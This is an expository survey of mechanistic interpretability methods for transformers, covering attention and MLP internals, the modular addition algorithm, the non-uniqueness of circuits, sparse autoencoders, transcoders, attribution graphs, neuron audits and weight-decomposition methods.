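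The evidence that a block contributes to an answer is strongest when ablating the block does more damage than control ablations, and patching in its output from a second prompt changes the answer to the one expected for that prompt. The patching result is more specific than a loss of accuracy, because a general disturbance would rarely change "Rome" to "Paris".

Such evidence would still not settle the mechanism claim, because it can't distinguish between different ways of computing the same update. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene inside the block, on the heads, the attention weights or the neurons.

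## Computation inside a block that its output does not show

A researcher who has a block's weights and the states entering it at every position can recompute everything inside it, including every attention score, every head's output and every neuron's value. The block's output alone is not enough to recover most of these quantities, because the block adds many of them together and passes on only the total.

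### Where a head looks

Write $x_j$ for the normalized state at position $j$. Leaving out position information and constant terms, a head of size $d$ at position $p$ computes

$$s_{pj} = \frac{x_p^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad y_p = \sum_j \alpha_{pj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where the softmax turns the scores $s_{pj}$ into the weights $\alpha_{pj}$. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, analyse the two formulas separately, because the first determines where the head looks and the second what it writes. The query and key matrices affect the block's output only through the weights, and the head multiplies those weights by values and adds up the results before anything reaches the residual stream.

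Rosario Freytes works out which differences each of these steps discards. In the toy block, attention adds $(0, 3)$ at "is" and the MLP adds $(0, -2)$. Each row below gives two different calculations with the same result.

| Step | One calculation | Another with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting a value | Weight 1, value (0, 3) | Weight 0.5, value (0, 6) |
| Adding over tokens | (0, 3) from "France", nothing from "capital" | (0, 1) from "France", (0, 2) from "capital" |
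| Adding over heads | (0, 3) from one head | (0, 5) from one head, (0, −2) from another |
| Adding the sublayers | Attention (0, 3), MLP (0, −2) | Attention (0, 1), MLP (0, 0) |

The block update doesn't show which tokens a head attended to, even when it shows what information the head added. A researcher who has the block's weights and incoming states can recompute the attention weights exactly. But individual entries of a query or key have no fixed meaning, because multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every attention score unchanged.

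One head can also do several jobs at once. Ahmad and colleagues split each head's matrices into a sum of simple ones, each detecting one direction in its input and writing one direction to its output. They then trained a weight between 0 and 1 for every direction, to switch off as many directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. They used the same task as Makelov and colleagues, working out who received something, and found that heads earlier researchers had labelled "name movers" relied on a few directions with overlapping functions. The count of jobs per head is approximate, because the method forces these directions to be at right angles to one another and a model's own subfunctions need not be.

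### Writes that cancel

In the update $(0, 3) + (0, -2) = (0, 1)$, two writes of lengths 3 and 2 partly cancel, leaving an update of length 1. If the $(0, 3)$ is itself the sum of $(0, 5)$ and $(0, -2)$ from two heads, the lengths of the three writes add up to 9, while the update still has length 1.

The two cancellations have different consequences. Heads in a block run in parallel, so when two of them write in opposite directions, other components receive only their sum. Only that sum matters on this input, though the two heads may not cancel on another. The MLP, by contrast, runs after attention and receives the full $(0, 3)$ before it subtracts anything. An analyst who sees only the block's small update would miss a signal that the MLP may have used.

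Anyone who knows the output matrix can sometimes undo the first sum. If the sizes of the heads add up to the width of the stream, the head outputs together contain as many numbers as $a_l$, and it is usually possible to solve for what each head computed. This requires $a_l$ on its own, so it can't be done from the block update, which also includes the MLP's output.

### A result that exists only between attention and the MLP

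A block can carry out two steps of reasoning and output only the result of the second. Suppose the stream has three entries, where the second stands for "France" and the third for "Paris", and the state at "is" starts at $(10, 0, 0)$.

1. Attention copies "France" from earlier in the text and adds $(0, 3, 0)$.
2. The MLP detects "France", looks up its capital, and removes the signal it has used. It adds $(0, -3, 4)$.

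The state after the block is $(10, 0, 4)$. "Paris" now appears at "is", but "France" is absent from that position both before and after the block. An analyst who sees only block states might conclude that attention copied "Paris" from another position, when the MLP produced it from "France". Recording the stream between the sublayers, $(10, 3, 0)$, would correct the mistake. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP step would have to happen in the next block, and "France" would appear in the state between the two blocks.

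### Neurons with no trace in the output

Every MLP with more neurons ($n$) than the stream has entries ($d$) has at least $n - d$ of the directions without effect that Makelov and colleagues warned about. The first row of the table describes a small transformer for modular addition from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Entries in the stream | Directions with no effect (at least) |
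|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition model | 512 | 128 | 384 |
| Domyn Edge | 9,728 | 2,560 | 7,168 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12,288 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

An MLP with 14,336 neurons and a stream of 4,096 would have at least 10,240.

This count gives the number of directions in which the neuron values could vary without changing the MLP's output, but it doesn't measure how much information the MLP loses in practice. The neuron values are all computed from one stream vector, so in Qwen3-8B the patterns that occur lie on a curved surface of at most 4,096 dimensions within the 12,288-dimensional space. Two different patterns on that surface may well produce different outputs.

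The output does not show how much each neuron contributed. Forty neurons may each have supplied a little of the $(0, -2)$, or one neuron may have supplied all of it.

### Which experts ran

In a mixture-of-experts model, where many experts share the MLP's work, a small matrix called the router scores each of them from the normalized stream $x$, and the block keeps the set $T$ of experts with the highest scores:

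$$m = \sum_{e \in T} g_e(x)\, E_e(x).$$

Here $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e(x)$ is its weight. Only the weighted sum reaches the residual stream. A block output of $(0, -2)$ could come from one expert at full weight, or from an expert that returned $(0, -4)$ at half weight and another that returned $(0, 0)$.

Routing also makes a discrete choice of experts that the block's output may not show. If the last expert to qualify has a score of 1.01 and the next has 1.00, a tiny change in $x$ can swap them. Two nearly identical states may then pass through different weights, and their updates may still look alike. A researcher who has the residual stream after attention and the router's weights can recompute the choice.

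### Same outputs, different algorithms

An analyst might hope to work backwards from outputs if there were enough of them. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose an MLP has to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. Two neurons can do this in at least two ways:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1),$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x).$$

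| Input $(x, y)$ | Neurons in $f$ | $f$ | Neurons in $g$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

The first network, $f$, adds its inputs and checks whether the total is close to 1. The second, $g$, measures how far apart the inputs are. Their outputs are identical on the four inputs made of zeros and ones, so an analyst can't use those outputs to determine which algorithm is running or what it will do at $(2, 0)$. The analyst can determine both from the neurons, because their activations are the same for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in $f$ but not in $g$.

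Testing more inputs would separate these two networks, but it would not always help. Rosario Freytes proves that a block's input-output map does not determine its inner structure, even if one also knows how many parameters the block has. He compares two blocks, each with a stream of two entries, one attention head and 33 parameters. In the first, the head's values have one entry and the MLP has two hidden neurons, while in the second, the values have two entries and the MLP has one hidden neuron. He sets the output matrices and output biases of both sublayers to zero, so each block returns its input unchanged.

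This is a degenerate case, since neither block uses its inner structure. It is enough for the theorem, and less artificial cases are easy to build. For example, replacing a neuron with two copies whose output weights are half as large changes the inside of a block but not its map, though the result is hardly a new algorithm. The theorem rules out any general method for recovering the inside of a block from its map, but it doesn't show that trained blocks with the same map often work in importantly different ways.

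Even the degenerate blocks differ in how they would learn. The gradient for an output matrix is the product of the hidden values it receives and a signal from later in the network about how the output should change. The two blocks have different hidden values, so one more step of training would generally make their maps differ. Rosario Freytes draws from this the practical rule that an analyst may drop the inner detail if the quantity under study can still be worked out from what remains. Under this rule, an analyst may drop the detail when studying a block's effect on the next state, but not when studying its behaviour under further training.

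### An algorithm found in neurons and weights

The modular addition model is the best-known case in which researchers recovered a whole algorithm from inside a block. Nanda and colleagues trained the model to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It has four attention heads, no normalization and only one block, so its only block boundaries are the start and end of the calculation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. Any correct method of adding would give the same answers, so the answers alone couldn't show which method the model had learned.

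Its method works like turning a dial:

1. The embedding turns each number into a position on several circles. For the circle with frequency $k$, number $a$ becomes $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the two positions into the position of the sum. Writing $\theta$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for the angle $w_k b$, they use identities such as

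$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi.$$

3. The output matrices compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every possible answer $c$ and add the results over the frequencies.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but a single frequency can't reliably identify that answer. The model uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, the wrong answer's total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

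Nanda and colleagues checked each step against the model. The matrix that maps neurons to scores is almost entirely made up of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and approximating it with these directions leaves an error below 0.55% of its size. Along those directions, the predicted functions of $a+b$ explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neuron values. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, and replacing them with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

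Ablations supported the account. Keeping only the ten directions in the neuron values halved the loss. Removing those ten and keeping the other 502 raised the loss from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. The matrix sizes guarantee only that 384 of the 512 directions have no effect, so the model used far fewer directions than the architecture allows.

Here the block's output contains the sines and cosines of the sum, and an analyst who knew which directions to look for could find them. The products used to compute those values are in the attention weights and the neurons.

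The training run is even clearer evidence that a mechanism can change without the outputs showing it. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the held-out pairs, but removing the five frequencies hurt performance on the training pairs more and more. The model was moving from memorized answers to the algorithm. It suddenly succeeded on new pairs only later, as training removed what was left of the memorized solution.

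A network's weights may contain parts of an algorithm even if the network never generalizes. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes MLPs that failed to generalize because too many of their training labels were wrong. The researchers built idealized networks from clean waves, using the phases of the waves in the failed networks' weights. The idealized networks reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. Because the researchers supplied the clean waves, the experiment is evidence that the weights held suitable phases, but not that the failed networks were adding.

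### Later accounts of modular addition

Having the weights doesn't settle how to describe them. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers learn modular addition in two distinct ways. In a "clock", attention produces the position of $a+b$ on the circle, as in Nanda and colleagues' account. In a "pizza", attention only adds the two vectors for $a$ and $b$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos w a + \cos w b\\ \sin w a + \sin w b\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

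The result's direction depends on $a + b$, but its length depends on $a - b$. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their vectors cancel and that frequency gives no information.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the clock and the pizza. They start from the finding that the input to each first-layer neuron is close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$. They prove that, under symmetry conditions on the waves' phases, the neurons of one frequency must together form one of two shapes, neither of which allows a clock. The shape is the pizza's disc if the two phases always match, and otherwise a torus, which keeps both positions separately.

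They then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each supposed kind. In both, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency, and the points formed a disc. The neurons in both were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of the pizza algorithm. These similarities are good evidence that the networks do not differ at that stage, but weaker evidence that the later computation is the same, because similar representations can feed different computations.

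One of Zhong and colleagues' tests uses only the model's output scores. It measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its total variation. They reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza, and set the dividing line at 0.6. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained with several learning rules, all on the clock side. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, such a score identifies a pattern in the outputs but not a separate way of combining $a$ and $b$.

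Other accounts describe the calculation more abstractly. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the exact theorem, one can identify a number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each frequency in the networks narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, about 8 apart at frequency 14, for example, and combining the frequencies leaves only one candidate. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) instead describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves. These descriptions needn't conflict with Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric account, since one calculation can fit all of them.

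A poor choice of description can also make a simple mechanism look complicated. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using the wrong Fourier transform. If each number is written as a power of a fixed base, multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When analyzed with a transform suited to these exponents, a one-block transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 also used only a few frequencies.

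### How many explanations fit one network

Researchers usually look for a single circuit behind a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence lead to only one answer. They trained an MLP to compute exclusive-or. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every candidate.

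The first search found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled with logic gates in 535.8 ways that fitted the data. The second search started instead from two possible algorithms and looked for neurons whose values, when swapped between inputs, behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps. This stricter test still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

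The median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a more demanding task constrains the explanation.

So many descriptions fit partly because these networks handle only a few inputs, as with $f$ and $g$. The weights fix every neuron's value for any input, so the ambiguity is in which neurons to credit and what to call the things they represent. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. For someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

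*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a similar ambiguity in language models. Yavuz used questions that needed two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with the values they took when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character?"). This usually moved the model's preference from the final answer, "Scar", to the intermediate one, "Simba", while replacing the values of random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

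| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions on which two subsets with no neuron in common each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Yavuz identified these separate subsets from the two answers' scores and did not check them by generating text. These subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, which suggests that in some cases a small contribution from almost any relevant neurons may be enough. Values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from introducing "Simba".

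Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each circuit's distinctive connections also helped on the other tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also gave different circuits.

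Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The circuits in these models differed in both structure and function, and the tests found both differences. The method would still miss specialization at particular token positions or among features inside one head or MLP, because its circuits treat each head or MLP as a single unit.

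## Units of analysis inside and across blocks

A circuit can only be as fine-grained as its units. Researchers have tried several alternatives to whole heads and MLPs, including units smaller than a head and units that span multiple blocks. They differ in what they start from, what they must reproduce, and which part of the computation they leave out.

### Sparse autoencoders on block states

A sparse autoencoder takes a block state and has to rebuild that same state from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. A common version computes

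$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. Researchers call each entry of $z$ a feature, and hope that the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in which the model stores some concept.

This training uses neither the block's weights nor the later blocks. In the earlier example, attention copied "France" to a position and the MLP replaced it with "Paris". A perfect autoencoder on the block states would list "Paris" but not "France", because "France" was present only between the two sublayers.

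A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually get a language model to describe them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good descriptions indicate that the features reflect something the model learned. They gave Llama 3.1 70B passages on which a feature was active and had it write an explanation. They then gave it passages with certain tokens marked, some correctly and some not, and had it use the explanation to identify which marks were correct.

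They did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies with randomized weights. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token, so that "cat" never had the same embedding twice.

In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random copies overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The reconstruction errors were also similar. Random copies of the smallest models scored lower, which fits an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which the scores separated trained from random models.

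A random transformer can do well because it still gives each token a consistent embedding, and the residual stream carries that embedding up through every block. A feature that responds only to "cat" is easy to find and easy to explain. Heap and colleagues checked for such features by measuring how widely a feature's activity spreads over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token scores zero. In the trained models this number rose with depth. In the random copies it was generally lower and did not rise. So the trained models' features do differ from the random ones, but the explanation scores fail to register the difference. Heap and colleagues recommend running a random baseline routinely, and without one a high score is weak evidence that a feature has anything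 to do with what the blocks learned to compute.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has a harder task than an autoencoder. It receives the input of an MLP and has to predict the MLP's output, so it must imitate the step between them. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders for FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. Apart from an adjustment for the stage of image generation, each one computes

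$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimizes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2}{\text{variance of } \mathrm{MLP}(x)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The second term penalizes activity, so only a few features respond to any one input.

In the toy block, the MLP receives about $(1.35, 0.41)$ and returns $(0, -2)$. An autoencoder on the MLP's output would receive $(0, -2)$ and return it. A transcoder could produce the same output from the MLP's input, using one feature that multiplies the input's second entry by 4.9 and writes the product along $(0, -1)$. From this feature, the researcher would learn what the MLP responds to as well as what it adds.

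At three depths of FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders to predict the MLP's output from its input, and autoencoders of identical design to reconstruct that output from itself. The transcoders matched the autoencoders or did slightly better on the trade-off between accuracy and number of active features.

A transcoder can match a block's outputs well and still use a different algorithm. The two exclusive-or networks from the previous section agree on every input made of zeros and ones, so a transcoder trained on the outputs of one could learn the other. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also object that a transcoder has its own matrices, which bear no simple relation to the model's. A researcher who understands the transcoder may therefore still not know which of the model's weights to edit, or how the model will behave on text unlike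 the transcoder's training data.

Cross-layer transcoders loosen the link to individual blocks further. A feature that reads the stream at block $k$ may write to the MLP output of that block and of every later one, so the predicted output at block $l$ is

$$\hat m_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, z_k + b_l.$$

If a model strengthens the same signal over five successive blocks, five ordinary transcoders need one feature each, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent the signal with a single feature. The description is shorter, but it may attribute to block 3 something that the neurons of block 7 computed, which makes it a poor guide to what any particular block contributes.

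### Attribution graphs

Transcoders are useful mainly because researchers can connect their features into a graph. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method for language models in 2025, and Mazur and colleagues adapted it to images. For one input, they run the model once and then build a replacement for it with three changes:

1. Each normalization divides by the number it used in that run.
2. Each attention sublayer uses the attention weights from that run.
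3. Each MLP gives way to its transcoder plus a stored correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong.

As long as the same features stay active, everything left in the replacement is linear. The input to any chosen feature then splits exactly into contributions from earlier features, from the stored corrections and from the original embeddings, plus a constant. The contribution of feature $i$ is

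$$A_i = z_i\,(g \cdot d_i),$$

where $z_i$ is its activation, $d_i$ is the vector it writes, and $g$ is the derivative of the chosen feature's input with respect to the stream at that point. This is Elhage and colleagues' idea of virtual weights again, with transcoders to carry it through the MLPs.

On the original input, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model, but the corrections guarantee this however bad the transcoders are, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness. A better sign is that little of the total passes through the corrections, which appear in the graph as error nodes. Simplifying the graph adds further error. A typical FLUX.1 graph starts with about 10,000 nodes. Merging the nodes for the same feature at different positions leaves 900 to 1,000, joined by several hundred thousand edges. Pruning then removes about 90% of the edges and raises the average relative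 error by about 4 percentage points.

The strongest test of a graph is to change one of its features and check for the predicted effect on the model. Mazur and colleagues ran ten such experiments on FLUX.1, in which people judged pairs of images without knowing which one came from the altered run. When the model kept generating an object in its usual colour despite the prompt, changing features chosen from the graph fixed the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also ruined the object less often than changing features that merely tended to be active at the same time. This is good evidence that the graphs contain real causal paths, but it comes from selected cases. The researchers built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis.

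For language models, the evidence on faithfulness is less favourable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their own method, which splits up the weights, with both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on a small model. Their method needed fewer active parts to reach a given accuracy. They conclude that methods based on activations have not yet achieved fully satisfactory faithfulness.

### Why fixed attention patterns leave a gap

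The second change in the list removes a whole kind of cause from the graph. A head's output is $y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is what the head would copy from it. A small change in the stream alters both factors:

$$dy = \sum_j \alpha_j\,dv_j + \sum_j d\alpha_j\,v_j.$$

The graph contains the first sum and omits the second. It can show that a head brought "France" to the current position, but not what made the head attend to "France".

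In a text that mentions Germany and then asks for the capital of France, an attention head might give "France" a score of 3 and "Germany" a score of 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Copying "France" at full weight would add 4 to the score of "Paris", and copying "Germany" would add nothing, so the head adds about 3.5. If a researcher suppresses a feature in the query that marks which country the question is about, and the two attention scores become equal, the head splits its attention evenly and adds only 2. A feature graph with no edge from that feature to the attention weights would still predict 3.5.

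Attribution graphs omit the computation that determines where a head attends, which for some tasks is most of the mechanism. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket models, depth and distance seemed to matter because they helped determine where a head attended. An attribution graph of such a model would show information arriving from the correct bracket, but not why the head attended to that bracket.

A researcher can analyse the attention scores separately, but each score is a product of a query and a key, so it depends on pairs of features, one from each position. With 100 active features at each of two positions, one score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair.

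### Singular directions of heads and MLPs

The units so far come from an extra network that someone has to train. Ahmad and colleagues get theirs from the model's own matrices, using the singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term connects an input direction $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The terms add up to $W$ exactly, and finding them takes no data. The data come in when the researchers train the weights $m_i$, described earlier, that switch off the terms a task doesn't need. The training minimizes

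$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

where $p$ is the original model's prediction and $p_m$ is the prediction with the weights in place. In the MLPs and in the part of each head that copies information, a term with a low weight receives activations from a second, altered prompt instead of falling silent, as in activation patching.

This was tried on GPT-2 small with three tasks: identifying who received something, continuing a text with a number greater than an earlier one, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name.

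| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Same prediction as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received something | 91% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Greater number | 95% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Pronoun | 97% | 0.13 | 86% |

On the number task, the reduced model made the same prediction as the full one only a third of the time (last column), even though its divergence was about the same as on the first task. The small divergences suggest that a few directions are enough, but the predictions on the number task give this less support.

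Head 9.6 in GPT-2 small shows what the finer view can add. Earlier researchers had given it a single role, moving names to the end of the sentence. Ahmad and colleagues found one direction that separated names (average activation +3.5) from actions such as "went" and "gave" (−4.4). A second responded strongly to people and more weakly when they were mentioned again, and a third picked out the first token of the text. They also found directions that favoured "he" or "she", and could flip the model's choice of pronoun every time by rescaling these directions.

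The pronoun result shows that those directions affect the output. For the directions in head 9.6, most of the evidence is a list of tokens with high and low activations, and Ahmad and colleagues say they have not established each direction's causal role. They also analyse every matrix separately, so the method does not show how directions in different heads work together.

### The return of the single neuron

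An MLP neuron is a unit with one input direction and one output direction, and the model's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But Anthropic (2023) judged neurons to be poor units for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That judgement was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders.

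Several results from 2026 suggest that individual neurons can be useful units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits with derivatives. In the 12-layer model that Oskin studied most closely, 53 neurons and attention channels accounted for 90% of a prediction's net score, and removing 13 particular ones changed the answer. In twelve models trained by other people, with up to 7 billion parameters, between 2 and 16 components were enough to produce the predicted token.

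A short list of neurons explains little unless people can tell what each neuron does. In the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 15, 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that people usually can, though Cammarata had earlier helped spread the opposite view. The essay reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a V-shape detector. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, foxes' faces and pointed flames also activate the neuron, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

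For language models, Cammarata audited neurons with the help of modern AI tools, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles.

| Model | Share with one main job | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% | An automated project in 2023 had interpreted 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, neuron poles | About 90% | About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained |

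The figures for GPT-2 XL come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and those for Qwen3-32B come from extracts of the essay in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, and explains the remaining mixtures by what the essay calls recursive generalization. For example, a neuron that detects "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" and so seems unrelated to it without the intermediate step.

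The strength of the audit's evidence depends on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines this too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the two figures come from different models as well as different tools. The audit was also preliminary, and the technical paper is still to come. With a sample of 500, chance alone could move the GPT-2 XL figure by about 4 points either way, but the choice of definition matters much more.

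A random baseline would help here too, as it did for autoencoders, because a network can become easier to interpret as it gets worse. In Oskin's work, three of eight training runs of the same model went wrong, and the resulting bad models scored higher than the good ones (41 to 49, against 34 to 38) on a test of how well a neuron's weights identify its inputs.

Naming neurons also doesn't explain how they combine. Ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$ might each have a clear description, such as "$x$ is above 3", but none of these descriptions would include squaring. Nanda raises a similar concern about safety, that a harmless-looking neuron could be part of a harmful plan when it is active alongside another.

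### Splitting the weights

Goodfire argues that researchers who want to understand a model's computation should decompose its weights, which carry out the computation, rather than its activations, which are the computation's inputs and results. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the first such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The method looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

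The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which its authors call VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece detects the direction $V_c$ and writes the direction $U_c$, and $\Delta$ is the remainder that the pieces don't capture. This decomposition is similar in form to Ahmad and colleagues', but its directions needn't be at right angles, and it can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. These differences matter if the model represents more signals in a vector than the vector has entries.

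On most inputs, most pieces should be unnecessary. A piece with $V_c = (0, 1)$ does nothing to the input $(10, 0)$, for example, so removing it for that input changes nothing. A small network trained alongside the pieces gives each one an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out $\Delta$ and some further terms, the goal is to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{g_c(x)\,\le\, m_c\,\le\, 1} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(x; W)\,\Vert\, f(x; \textstyle\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_c g_c(x)\Bigr].$$

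The last term rewards labeling pieces as unimportant. The first term tests those labels by letting an adversary shrink the supposedly unimportant pieces in whatever combination does the most damage.

The method uses an adversary because the effects of different pieces can cancel. Suppose 50 pieces each add 0.1 to a token's score and 50 others each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 changes nothing, so they look unimportant. Shrinking each by a random amount, as an earlier version of the method did, typically shifts the score by only about 0.3. An adversary that removes just the 50 negative pieces shifts it by 5, which shows that the pieces do affect the score. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the adversary was important for finding which pieces a prediction depends on, and suggests that this casts doubt on some subnetworks found in other ways.

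In toy models, where researchers know the right answer in advance, methods of this kind have recovered mechanisms that do not correspond to single neurons, heads or layers, including some that work on overlapping signals. They have also identified the induction heads in a small transformer trained on a copying task.

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces of its attention matrices usually spanned several heads, which suggests that a head is sometimes too large a unit for one purpose and too small for another. The method also addresses the gap in attribution graphs. If the query matrix splits into pieces $a$ and the key matrix into pieces $b$, then an attention score (before scaling, and without position information) is

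$$\sum_{a,b} (V_a \cdot x_p)\,(U_a \cdot U_b)\,(V_b \cdot x_j).$$

Each term identifies a signal at the current position and a signal at the earlier one that together increase attention from the current position to the earlier one. For instance, the researchers found a query piece that responds to certain forms of "to be" and combines with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. They also traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her", and edited its weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

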